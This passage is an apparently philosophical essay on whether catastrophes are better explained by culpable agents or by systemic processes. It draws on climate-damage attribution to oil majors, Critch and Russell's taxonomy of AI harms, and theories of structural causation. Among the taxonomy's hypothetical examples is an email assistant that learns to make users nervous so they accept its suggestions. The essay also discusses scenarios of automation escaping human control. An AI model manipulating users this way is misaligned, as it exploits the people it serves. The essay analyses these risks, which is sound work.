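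Next, they used patterns from larger climate models to estimate how much this contribution had heated the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they applied an estimated relationship between extreme heat and economic growth. Making those five days 1°C hotter reduces growth by more than one percentage point in tropical regions but has only a modest effect in temperate ones. They repeated the loss calculation 10,000 times to reflect the uncertainty in all these steps.

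They conclude that the world economy would have been $28 trillion richer over 1991–2020 without the extreme heat caused by 111 producers, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco accounts for $2.05 trillion of this, Gazprom for about $2 trillion and Chevron for $1.98 trillion. The losses rise almost in a straight line with emissions, by $834 billion for each percentage point of the world total since 1850, so removing any one company's emissions would have reduced the damage. That is why the test works here and fails for the ten firms.

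Callahan and Mankin hold everything outside the climate constant, including the global oil trade, so in their alternative history nobody else sells the oil that Chevron would have sold. They also have to choose a date from which to count emissions, and the climate model cannot show which date is fair. A company responsible for 5 percent of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if counting starts in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990.

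The estimates are also much less certain for single events, which many plaintiffs sue over. Callahan and Mankin put Chevron's share of the losses from Russia's 2010 heatwave at $2.8 billion, but their range is from a loss of $7.69 billion to a gain of $0.99 billion.

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. They estimate that 180 producers caused 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, and that the 14 largest caused 0.33°C. These figures are easy to interpret because temperature contributions roughly add up. They also asked how much more likely each producer had made each heatwave, which is harder to interpret because probabilities don't add up in the same way.

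To solve this, they calculated how much a heatwave's probability would fall if they removed one producer from the actual world, and how much it would rise if they added that producer to a world without the other contributors. Then they averaged the two results. This method would also fail for the ten firms. Removing one firm from ten doesn't prevent the catastrophe and adding one firm to none doesn't start it, so each firm would score zero in both calculations. The method works for heatwaves because their probability tends to rise with each bit of warming, instead of jumping from zero to one at a single point.

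According to Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms*, Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, although they made the heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average. Even emissions from Elgaugol, the smallest producer on the list, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely.

These multiples compare each producer's contribution with the probability before industrialization, which for some heatwaves was almost zero. Suppose a heatwave once had a yearly probability of one in a billion and now has a probability of one in 50. A company that accounts for a thousandth of the increase has added one in 50,000, which is 20,000 times the original probability. But if that company had never existed, the yearly probability would still be almost exactly one in 50. So "20,000 times more likely" is correct, but it doesn't mean that the heatwave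 would not have happened without this company.

Quilcaille and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that such a producer's emissions alone would have made these heatwaves possible, because half of their average comes from a world that everyone else has already warmed. The numbers for particular companies are also uncertain, largely because the worst heatwaves are so rare, as Scientific American pointed out. The finding that each producer added something is better supported than any particular multiple.

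Better evidence of causation may not be enough to win in court. In 2018 a judge dismissed New York's case against five fossil fuel companies on the grounds that judges should not make climate policy. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate suits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to liability damages.

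### Producers, consumers and states

These studies assign a tonne of carbon dioxide from a car's exhaust to the company that produced the oil. One could just as well assign it to the driver, the driver's country or the government that owns the oil company. The but-for test doesn't single out one of them, because they all meet it. The emissions required both the oil and the journey, for example. If producers and consumers are each assigned the full tonne, their contributions add up to twice the actual emissions, which is fine as long as nobody treats the figures as shares of one total.

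Quilcaille and colleagues say that assigning responsibility to producers is a modelling choice that leaves room for other ways of allocating it. One reason to choose producers is that they profit from the fuel. Callahan and Mankin add that fossil fuel companies have predicted climate change accurately since the 1970s and have used their power to cast doubt on it. People who drove cars in 1985 probably knew much less about how the fuel affected the climate.

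The case for including consumers is that they wanted the energy and benefited from it. Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity but don't count it. They argue that a drug company must warn patients about side effects, however useful the drug is, and that the people who suffer most from extreme heat have gained least from fossil fuels. That is a good argument for compensating those people, but a less convincing one for making producers pay the whole bill, since many consumers who gained a great deal are rich enough to pay part of it.

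It has become harder to trace carbon emissions to companies without including states. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that the number of companies behind half of the world's fossil carbon emissions had fallen from 38 five years earlier. This is not simply a concentration of corporate power, because state-owned companies produced more than half of that year's fossil fuel emissions, according to the summary in Climate Attribution's *Carbon Majors* (2026). The companies at the top of the ranking in Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*, including Saudi Aramco, Coal India and Gazprom, are all state-owned.

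*32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* notes that most of the governments that control these companies also opposed a roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels at the COP30 climate conference. In cases like these it makes more sense to treat the government as the agent, because it decides how much the company produces and helps decide whether the rules change.

Courts have sometimes treated states as responsible agents too. In 2015 the Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, won a ruling that the Netherlands had breached its duty of care by not reducing emissions. The court didn't have to decide how much of the warming was due to Shell and how much to Dutch motorists.

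### Luke Kemp's agents of doom

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), thinks that identifying the culprits is the right way to understand catastrophic risk in general. He made the argument in a BBC article. CSER's notice of the article, *Agents of Doom*, summarises his thesis as the claim that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power".

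In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames these threats on the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. He rejects the idea that humanity as a whole or human nature creates them.

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) extends the argument to the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He concludes that most people are fairly egalitarian but that rich, status-obsessed elites lead their societies to ruin. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) reports his view that unequal wealth is a primary cause of the ecological collapses of the past 12,000 years.

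Kemp is right that most people could not create these dangers if they tried. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models. When someone says that "we" are risking a nuclear war, it is fair to ask which people they mean.

Powerful agents can also cause harm that a tally of their direct contributions leaves out. Suppose two of the ten firms have secret test results showing that a catastrophe is coming, and the other eight speed because they think it is safe. If publishing the results would have prevented the catastrophe by leading at least five firms to hold back, then the secrecy is a but-for cause, although no single firm's speeding is. Oil companies may have caused harm in a similar way. Callahan and Mankin's method subtracts the emissions from Chevron's own products, but it would not count any emissions from other companies that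 continued because the industry had delayed regulation. If the delay was long, the best-informed companies' contribution could be much larger than their share of the oil.

However, Kemp's argument fits nuclear weapons better than it fits warming, because responsibility for warming is much less concentrated. On Quilcaille and colleagues' figures, about three quarters of warming would remain without the 14 largest producers, and almost half without all 180. Part of the remainder comes from farming and changes in land use, which involve a vast number of people. Some of the largest producers, such as the former Soviet Union and China's coal industry, are also hard to picture as small groups.

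A small number of culprits doesn't rule out a systemic explanation either. A state may build nuclear weapons because its rival has them, and nine states can be trapped in an arms race just as ten firms can in a market. Kemp himself mentions competition among elites when discussing collapse. His phrase "unchecked power" arguably describes a situation more than a person, because it suggests that the danger would remain if someone else held that power. To show that particular people were the problem, he would need cases in which other people had similar power and used it safely.

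### Sorting AI risks by who produces them

Kemp includes AI among the dangers that small groups produce. Critch and Russell leave that open and sort possible harms by asking whose actions lead to them, whether those agents are unified and whether they act deliberately. Their decision tree has six end points:

| Type | When a harm belongs here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable for the technology | Employers and police use the same prediction software, which keeps innocent people out of work and then leads police to suspect them |
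| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a major effect on society | A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous |
| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators anticipated harm but did not intend it | A company's automated tests win users by creating problems that only its own tools solve, and managers ignore employees who object |
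| 5. Criminal weaponization | The creators intended harm and were not mainly acting for a state | Terrorists build an AI system for an attack |
| 6. State weaponization | The creators intended harm and were mainly acting for a state | A government uses AI in a war |

Critch and Russell borrowed the method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to make sure they have considered every way a system could fail. Each branch is a yes-or-no question, so every harm falls into some category. They admit that covering every case proves little by itself, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might help. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the scheme does not include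 the number of humans involved in causing a catastrophe as a variable.

A single agent can be accountable for a harm that takes a huge number of separate acts to produce. In one of Critch and Russell's examples, a chatbot persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. A million copies persuade a million people to do the same, and the park becomes badly overcrowded. No single conversation does noticeable harm, but one company released all the copies and could have foreseen the crowd. They discuss this under harms that are bigger than expected, and recommend that AI systems take account of how many copies of them are running.

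The order of the tree's questions affects how a catastrophe is classified. If ten separate AI companies move too fast, the resulting harm falls under diffusion of responsibility because no unified group is accountable, and the question of whether their managers knew the risk never comes up. If the companies merged and the same managers, now heads of ten divisions, made the same decisions with the same knowledge, a unified group would be accountable, and the harm would count as wilful indifference. The classification therefore depends on how the companies are organized as well as how they behave.

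For this reason, an investigator can't tell from the label "diffusion of responsibility" whether the individual companies were innocent. The label can apply to ten companies that all foresaw the harm and went ahead, or to companies whose products become dangerous only in combination. Critch and Russell worry particularly about the second possibility. They think somebody will eventually have to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, because those interactions could become harmful in ways that no single company would be responsible for preventing or even able to notice.

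## Explaining a catastrophe by the process that produced it

Companies that took part in a disaster sometimes blame "the market" or "the system." This can be an empty excuse, but it becomes an explanation when the words refer to a condition that would have led to the disaster even if the people involved had chosen differently or other people had been in their place.

### Sparks and droughts

If a camper drops a cigarette in a forest during a drought and starts a wildfire, the cigarette explains why the fire began on that day and in that spot. The drought explains why the forest burned that summer, because if the camper had stayed at home, lightning or a broken power line would probably have set it alight. Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, use the term "program explanation" for an explanation that cites a condition like the drought, which ensures that some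 cause or other will produce the outcome. The term is an analogy with computer programs, since a programmer can know what a program will do without knowing which electrical events in the machine will do it.

Suppose a hundred sparks fall in the forest during a summer drought, and each has a 5 percent chance of starting a wildfire. The chance of at least one wildfire is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. Preventing one spark hardly changes this, and preventing half of them only lowers it to 92 percent. In a wet summer, when each spark has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of at least one wildfire from all hundred is about 1 percent.

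A drought ensures a fire only where sparks are common. If only two sparks fell all summer, the chance of a fire would be just under 10 percent, and one careful camper could make a real difference. An explanation that cites competition is likewise incomplete until someone shows that enough rivals were able and willing to do what the culprit did.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny applies this idea to history. An actual-sequence explanation traces the chain of events that led to an outcome, while a robust-process explanation shows why many different chains would have led to it. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, trace the distinction to Jackson and Pettit's article. One of Sterelny's cases is Peter Turchin's theory that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability, whatever particular emperors decide. Sterelny attributes such outcomes to population-wide processes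 within fairly stable institutions that limit and bias people's decisions. He thinks history became more fragile with the rise of command-and-control institutions, presumably because one commander's order can redirect thousands of people. A market of independent firms resembles a population of this kind, but each firm may resemble a command-and-control institution internally.

Other philosophers of history have tied historical explanation to outcomes that could easily have been different. John Beatty, for example, thinks a narrative is worth telling because events might have gone differently at its turning points. Ereshefsky and Turner disagree, and use Sterelny's cases to argue that historians also explain outcomes that were very likely all along.

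Eric Desjardins argues that history matters to an outcome if earlier events change its probability, which suggests a way to measure how much an event mattered. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe that cannot come about in any other way. The catastrophe has a probability of 25 percent. If the first chance falls to 20 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 10 percent. But if the catastrophe were just as likely without the event, changing the first chance would make no difference. An outcome is robust with respect to a turning point if its probability is about the same whichever way the turning point goes. People who say that competition made a catastrophe inevitable are claiming both that the catastrophe was robust in this sense and that its probability was high.

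### Walkers, rivals and control loops

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch illustrates the term "robust agent-agnostic process" with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up, so the process is robust. Whoever is at the front tends to choose the route, but different people may be at the front at different times, so the process is also agent-agnostic. A process can have one property without the other. A tour group that keeps going when a tourist wanders off is robust, but it isn't agent-agnostic if only the guide knows the way.

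Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, some kind of feedback that brings it back on course after a disturbance. Among the walkers, the straggler notices the gap and speeds up. In the Production Web, his story of companies that automate until humans lose control, the control loop is competitive pressure, which favours faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including human labour.

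His variants of the story change the steps but keep this pressure. In the second version, software replaces engineers first, but one of the automated companies then develops an assistant that does the managers' work, so the managers lose their jobs anyway. In the third version, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their rules too or become less important. These governments try harder than those in the first version, but they fail because they are also competing.

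Because Critch wrote all three stories, they don't count as three separate observations. They show which differences Critch thinks are unimportant, but a writer could easily add a fourth version in which the strict countries trade with each other and resist the pressure. The claim that the process is robust depends on how strong that pressure is, which Critch takes for granted.

In a model, one can calculate the strength of a control loop. In the ten-firm example, a firm is 2 better off speeding than holding back, and a catastrophe follows if six or more firms speed. Suppose that all ten are speeding, that the catastrophe would leave each of them more than 2 worse off, and that it happens only if at least six are still speeding at the end of the year.

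| Firms that stop | Firms still speeding | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 | No firm can avert the catastrophe alone, so those that stopped gain 2 by starting again, and all ten speed |
| 4 | 6 | Any of the six could avert the catastrophe by stopping, but the other four would gain by starting again, so it depends on who moves first |
| 5 | 5 | No firm has a reason to change, and the catastrophe doesn't happen |

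This process recovers if any three firms stop, but not if any five do. It is agent-agnostic, because recovery depends only on how many firms stop, but its robustness is limited. If each firm would lose less than 2 in the catastrophe, the process would recover no matter how many firms stopped.

Competitive pressure also has no target, unlike a thermostat, the usual example of a control loop. A firm falls behind only relative to its rivals. If all ten firms slowed down together, none would be behind, and nothing would push the pace up until one of them saw that it could gain 2 by speeding. Similarly, nobody would drag the walkers back to the restaurant if they all decided to go home. Critch points out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

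### How a situation narrows choices

A competitive process consists of people's choices, so a systemic explanation also needs an account of how the situation affects those choices. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) begins by describing how she puts a treat inside a ball and throws it for her dog, and the ball rolls down a hill into a gully. To explain why the treat ended up there, it is more useful to know that it was in the ball than to trace its path inch by inch, because it would also have reached the gully if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger. A handful of loose treats would be different, because they would not constrain each other's movements. The three passersby who each ignored a trapped man were more like loose treats, whereas competing firms constrain each other.

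Her next example comes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it because her exam was the best and only one A was available. Saying that her exam was thoughtful and original isn't enough, because other students' exams may have been too. The teacher's rule also explains why the other 49 students didn't get an A, since only one student could get it however hard they all worked.

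Haslanger describes a social structure as a network of relations, such as being somebody's parent or employee. She distinguishes a position in the network from the person who occupies it. In an example she takes from other feminist philosophers, Lisa and Larry are equally talented and experienced, have no prejudices about gender roles and have just had a baby. They cannot afford decent childcare, and women in their community earn 75 percent as much as men on average, so it makes sense for Lisa to cut back on work. Because many couples do the same, employers come to expect women to leave and offer them lower pay and fewer good jobs. The next couple then faces the same choice. Another mother, Mona, might have a very different personality and upbringing and still do what Lisa did.

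Haslanger calls quitting Lisa's "only real option". This is too strong for the case as she describes it, because Lisa could work part-time or Larry could quit instead. If his pay is 100 and hers is 75, the family would lose 25 more if he quit than if she did, but he could still quit. By making one choice more expensive, a structure can explain a pattern across thousands of families even though no particular family had to follow it.

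*What is social structural explanation?* (Ross, 2023) builds on Haslanger's idea that structure constrains choice. In one case Ross discusses, Jason takes the first bus of the morning to a factory job that starts at 6 a.m. The city cancels the route, he cannot afford another way to travel, his manager has no later shift for him, and he loses the job. He wanted to go to work, so his preferences don't explain what happened.

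Ross rejects Haslanger's further idea that structure explains outcomes because individuals are parts of a larger whole. Jason is also part of a family, a church and the population of the Earth, and none of these explains why he lost his job. Ross thinks structure and individual choice are interacting causes, like the battery and switch of a flashlight, which are both needed to produce light.

She argues that structure differs from other causes because it acts as a constraint. It limits which outcomes are possible, people usually think of it as external to the process it limits, and it changes more slowly than the other causes. It also guides the outcome without triggering it. She illustrates this with a switch that an electrician can wire to either a light or a bell. The wiring determines whether the switch produces a flash or a ring, but neither happens until someone presses it.

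A single firm has to take its rivals' behaviour as given, so competition looks to it like such a constraint. This is less true for all ten firms together, because each is constrained largely by what the other nine do. Ross acknowledges that people create social structures, but she thinks a structure can act as an independent cause over a short enough period. The ten firms may be unable to change the rules of their market this month, but over several years they could lobby for a tax on speeding. Competition is therefore a better explanation of a decision one firm made in a week than of one the whole industry kept making for twenty years.

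### When only one option is left

The economist Spiro Latsis introduced a term in *Situational Determinism in Economics* (1972) that separates Jason, who had one possible outcome, from Lisa, who had several. In a "single-exit" situation, an agent has only one sensible course of action, so an observer can predict the action while knowing almost nothing about the agent. If a theatre with one door catches fire, the audience will head for the door. Latsis's main example is a seller under perfect competition, who must choose the most profitable output or go out of business. He contrasts this with an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, in which each seller has several reasonable strategies. To explain what one of these sellers does, an economist needs to know something about how it makes decisions.

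The size of a firm's financial cushion can determine whether it has to speed to survive. Suppose nine of the ten firms are speeding and the catastrophe has not yet happened. The tenth firm loses 9 if it holds back and 7 if it speeds. If it would make a profit of 8 before this loss, it ends up losing 1 by holding back or making 1 by speeding, so speeding is the only way to stay in business. If it would make 10, it can hold back and still make 1, although speeding would earn it 3. If it would make 4, it loses money either way. Speeding leaves the firm 2 better off in all three cases, but the firm can truthfully say that it had to speed to survive only in the first.

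Debra Satz and John Ferejohn use a similar idea in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) to explain why some economic theories work better than others. Rational-choice theories explain behaviour using what seems to be a psychological assumption, that people pursue their goals efficiently. But Satz and Ferejohn argue that these theories work best where competition leaves little room for psychology. They are more successful with firms than with consumers, and with political parties than with voters. A firm that ignores profits may close and a party that ignores votes loses power, but a shopper can keep making poor choices for decades. When rational-choice theory predicts a firm's behaviour well, the reason may be the firm's position in the market and not what its managers want.

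This also limits how much a systemic explanation can account for by itself. Syverson found wide productivity gaps between plants, which is a reason to doubt that most real firms are in single-exit situations. Where a firm could have survived in several ways, competition may explain why the dangerous choice was attractive, but explaining why the firm made it also requires looking at the managers' beliefs, habits and priorities.

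### Structural risk

Much of the writing about AI discusses these questions as "structural risk". Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the term in a 2019 article because they thought that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse overlooked how technology changes the situation in which everybody acts. They compare this to Europe's railways, which let armies mobilize quickly and so may have made the First World War more likely or larger, even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them. The situation also affects the technology, since competition influences how carefully people build and use it.

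In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian later divided structural risks into three groups. Some begin with social conditions, such as competition, that lead people to develop or use AI dangerously. Others begin with AI systems that change social conditions. In the third group, social conditions and AI systems keep making each other worse.

A risk can be structural without being robust. Critch considers Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspective fairly agent-agnostic but thinks they pay too little attention to the control loops that keep a process going. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 illustrates this criticism. Even if pressure inside the company led the engineers to switch off the emergency brake, it doesn't follow that others would have switched it off if those engineers had refused, or that somebody would have switched it off again if a manager had turned it back on.

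Kilian's third group does involve feedback, but feedback that makes things worse is different from feedback that restores a course. Critch gives an example of the first kind but doesn't distinguish it from the second. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly affects the others, and engineers often fix the resulting problems by adding more tight connections. Such a process can grow from a small beginning but may never start without it. In the ten-firm example, imitation can likewise lead all ten firms to speed, but only after one of them has tried speeding. Such an outcome can be very hard to stop and still depend on what one firm did at the start.

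### The missing mechanism

Some social scientists distrust explanations that cite structures because these do not show how the outcome came about. Jackson and Pettit discuss the social theorist Jon Elster, who assumes that an explanation is better simply for giving more detail about what produced the outcome. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Ross quotes, lists the lack of well-documented causal mechanisms among the great failures of systems theories. On this view, "competition caused the catastrophe" is at best the start of an explanation, which somebody still has to work out in terms of people, beliefs and decisions.

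However, more detail is not always better. A complete account of how the camper's cigarette set the forest on fire would leave out that lightning would have done so anyway. More detail about the actual fire can't supply that fact, because it concerns something that didn't happen.

Individualists also ask how a structure could affect people except through their own beliefs and desires. Jason's case is one example, because without a bus he will be late whatever he believes. Alchian's travellers are another. None of them knew where the petrol was, but its location determined who got through.

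Ross also gives a more general reply, based on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first, under some background conditions, would change the second. If the city had kept the bus, Jason would have kept his job, so cancelling the bus caused him to lose it. Scientists often identify causes this way before they know the mechanism, and Ross cites the first proof that bacteria cause disease and randomized controlled trials as examples. She adds that demanding a mechanism would rule out many ordinary explanations that cite an absence, because no chain of physical steps connects an absent bus to a lost job.

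This is a good defence of explanations that researchers can test by changing the structure. A city can restore a bus route and see who keeps their job, but nobody can rerun the world economy with less competition. Explanations of a large, unrepeatable catastrophe have to rely more on evidence about mechanisms, which makes Elster's preference for detail more reasonable.

Knowing the mechanism can also change the prediction. In the ten-firm example, firms that calculate can stop once five are speeding, while firms that copy the most profitable firm go past five. "Competitive pressure" describes both industries, but only the industry of copiers is heading for catastrophe. Critch's demand for a control loop is partly a demand for this kind of detail, because meeting it requires explaining what pushes a straying firm back.

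### What would count against robustness

After something has happened, it is easy to say that competition caused it. Pressure from rivals can be used to explain both why a firm rushed out a dangerous product and why it delayed the product to protect its reputation. Ereshefsky and Turner think that the direction of a historical narrative can only be known in retrospect. Hindsight is acceptable in an account of what happened, but it is not enough to support a robustness claim, which is about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

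To make such a claim testable, its supporters have to specify the outcome, the disturbances that the process is supposed to survive, and how long it should take to recover. The theory that empires go through cycles of instability would be almost impossible to refute if it set no time limit, because hardly any empire stays calm forever. Turchin gives the cycles a rough length of two to three centuries, so an empire that stayed calm for much longer would count against the theory. The description of the outcome matters too. Many more possible futures fit "humans lose some control over the economy" than "humans die out for lack of oxygen", so evidence that the first is robust is not evidence that the second is.

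The most useful observations are of agents that refuse to take part. Suppose that, under some theory, each careful firm in an industry has a 90 percent chance of closing within five years. If the firms' fates are independent, the theory implies a probability of only about 1 in 270 that at least three of four such firms will still be open after that time. A theory that careful firms fall behind "eventually" would be compatible with the same result, so it is much less useful.

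It would also count against robustness if a dangerous firm closed and nobody took over its business, or if an industry slowed down after an accident and stayed slow once the publicity had faded. Historians can look for similar evidence in what happened after a change of leader. Managers' claims that they had no choice are weak evidence for robustness, because firms under investigation have a motive to blame the system.

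Where researchers have no refusals to examine, comparing industries can help. If similar competition leads to disaster in one industry and to high safety standards in another, competition alone doesn't explain the disaster. Critch describes the race to the bottom on safety among AI companies as a robust agent-agnostic process, but he also cites policy research that found precedents for races "to the top and middle". According to that research, the effects of competition are likely to vary by industry.

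In the third version of his story, countries with strict rules for automated companies either relax them or lose importance. One could test this step without waiting for the story's ending. If several large countries kept strict rules for decades while their economies grew as fast as those of their laxer neighbours, the step would be wrong, and the story would need another explanation for why regulation fails to stop the process.

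## Whether both explanations can be true at once

If one investigator attributes a catastrophe to the firms that rushed and another attributes it to the competition between them, both may be right. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that these two kinds of explanation are no more contradictory than chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. He calls them "complementary abstractions for intervening on the system".

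Many pairs of explanations describe the same events in different amounts of detail, and both can be true only if they agree about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a biologist says that a man died because a heart valve failed, and a chemist describes the calcium deposits that had stiffened it. These accounts are compatible. But if the chemist also said that removing the deposits would have saved him, and the biologist said that he would have died that week even with the deposits removed, at least one of them would be wrong.

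A market also differs from a body. A cell consists of chemicals, but an incentive exists before the choices it encourages and helps to cause them. In the ten-firm example, a firm could gain 3 by speeding before any firm had decided to do so. Two explanations can therefore be compatible because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail, or because they cite earlier and later steps in one chain of events. A well-known argument in the philosophy of mind challenges explanations of the first kind.

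### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, in works such as *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), asked how a thought can cause anything if events in the brain are already enough to move the body. The same reasoning applies to social structures:

1. A social structure can bring about an outcome only through what individuals do.
2. What the individuals do is enough to bring about the outcome.
3. An outcome does not have two separate sufficient causes at the same time, except by coincidence, as when two rocks hit a bottle at once.
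4. The structure and the individuals' acts are not a coincidence of this kind, because the structure works through the acts.
5. The structure is therefore not a cause in addition to the acts.

In the ten-firm example, the firms' decisions to release products without finishing the safety tests are enough to cause the catastrophe, without competition as an additional cause.

This argument does not work against incentives that exist before the decisions. If someone lights a fuse and dynamite brings down a building, the explosion is enough to bring it down, but lighting the fuse is still a cause. Kim's principle applies only to causes that occur at the same time. Without that limit, the last step in any causal chain would rule out every earlier step as a cause.

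An individualist should also be careful about using the argument. A firm can act only through its employees, and what they do is enough to bring about whatever the firm does. By the same reasoning, firms cause nothing beyond what their employees cause, and employees may cause nothing beyond what their brain cells cause. Someone who wants to remove markets from the explanation but keep Chevron or Uber in it needs a reason to apply the argument to markets but not to firms.

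The argument is more troubling when the structure does consist of people's acts. If nine firms are already speeding, much of the pressure on the tenth consists of their decisions to speed. Saying that both those decisions and the pressure led the tenth firm to speed looks like counting one cause twice.

### Relevant without producing anything

Jackson and Pettit reply by distinguishing what produces an effect from what is relevant to it. In one of their examples, water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. A group of molecules hit the glass hard enough to break it, and the temperature of the water ensured that some group would. They call the molecules causally efficacious and the temperature causally relevant. They can accept that only the molecules broke the glass and still hold that leaving out the temperature misses something important about why it cracked.

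This is the idea behind program explanation, and it fits the ten firms if each would lose less than 2 from the catastrophe. Every firm then gains by speeding, whatever the others do. This incentive ensured that at least six firms would speed, although it did not itself damage any product. A list of the firms that sped would not show that at least six were certain to do so.

Kim thought that such an account gave the higher level only an informational role, so that we can learn about the causes of the crack from the temperature, but the temperature isn't one of them. Mariam Thalos makes a similar complaint in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998), where she writes that Jackson and Pettit's account "fails to treat the problem in any importantly new way". The problem is how the social sciences can have a legitimate place alongside physics.

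Kim and Thalos have a good case that markets have no causal powers of their own, because Jackson and Pettit concede most of what Kim wanted to prove. The concession matters less for prevention. Turning down the heat will save the flask, and a tax of more than 2 on speeding will stop the ten firms, whether or not the temperature and the incentive count as causes. So Jackson and Pettit may have conceded too much. One influential theory would count both as causes because changing them changes the outcome.

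### How much detail belongs in a cause

That theory is James Woodward's interventionism, which Ross used to defend structural causes. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) stresses that the theory sets few conditions on what counts as a cause. Anything with at least two possible states can be a cause, as long as changing it would change the effect in some circumstances. Tickling causes laughter, for example, even though it would not make a furious person laugh. The change has to be like an ideal experiment, in which nothing else affects the result.

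Incentives and decisions both pass this test. The catastrophe would be avoided if speeding gained a firm only 0.5 instead of 3, because firms that calculate would hold back, or if five of ten speeding firms stopped. Woodward does not require a cause to be the only sufficient one, so the exclusion argument does not apply.

But this makes systemic explanations true without making them better than the alternatives. On Woodward's original view, the best explanation answers the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall points out that an account describing how every mechanism works will always answer more of these questions than one that doesn't. A full description of how each firm makes decisions would therefore be a better explanation than "competition led them to speed".

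Woodward later added a requirement called proportionality, which Stephen Yablo had proposed in *Mental Causation* (1992). A cause should be as specific as its effect requires, and no more. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red rather than because it was scarlet, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

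In the ten-firm example, "all ten firms sped" is like scarlet and "at least six firms sped" is like red, so proportionality favours the claim about six. This somewhat helps people who object to long lists of culprits, but the claim about six still describes what firms chose to do and leaves out why they chose it. Proportionality can support a less detailed individual explanation, but an explanation based on incentives needs a separate argument.

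Franklin-Hall doubts that proportionality can even settle which explanation is better. An explanation of the pigeon's pecking is incomplete until it states the alternative. If it contrasts a red target with one that isn't red, the bird pecks at the first and not the second. The same is true if it contrasts a scarlet target with a cyan one. Cause and effect match perfectly in both explanations, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, "all ten firms sped, instead of only these five" matches the catastrophe just as well as "at least six firms sped, instead of five or fewer".

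Franklin-Hall thinks explanations would be nearly empty if they had to cover every way in which the effect might have come about. This requirement would rule out the explanation that mentions only scarlet and cyan, but it would also rule out red. The pigeon would also peck if somebody fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain electrically, so the best explanation would be "it saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a shock to the cerebellum". Similarly, an ecologist could not explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes, but would have to say "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that buried the warrens".

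She then considers a preference for stable relationships, which hold under a wide range of background conditions. A cause that combines several routes depends on more conditions, since red targets make the pigeon peck only if there is light, and food does so only if the air carries its smell. Stability therefore seems to favour the simpler explanation that mentions only red. But all the necessary conditions can be written into the cause itself, which makes the relationship perfectly stable and the explanation even less informative.

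Her objection is a useful warning about robust-process explanations, which appeal mainly because they cover many possible chains of events. "Something about the situation would have led to disaster" covers more of them than "competitive pressure would have led to disaster", but it is a worse explanation. A systemic explanation has to be general because it identifies a common condition, as the drought was for the forest fires, not because it joins unrelated causes with "or".

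Franklin-Hall discusses two kinds of limits that might exclude the strange causes. One would allow only "natural" properties, and it requires some metaphysics to determine which properties are natural. The other is based on human interests. The philosopher John Campbell, for example, prefers causes that people can currently control. By that standard, a legislator might explain the catastrophe by the lack of a tax, while an engineer at one of the firms might explain it by her manager's decision.

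This fits Critch's description of his two views as abstractions that are useful for intervening. It also means that the better explanation depends on who is asking. The legislator's greater power over the market would not show that the market was the deeper cause.

### When it makes no difference who acts

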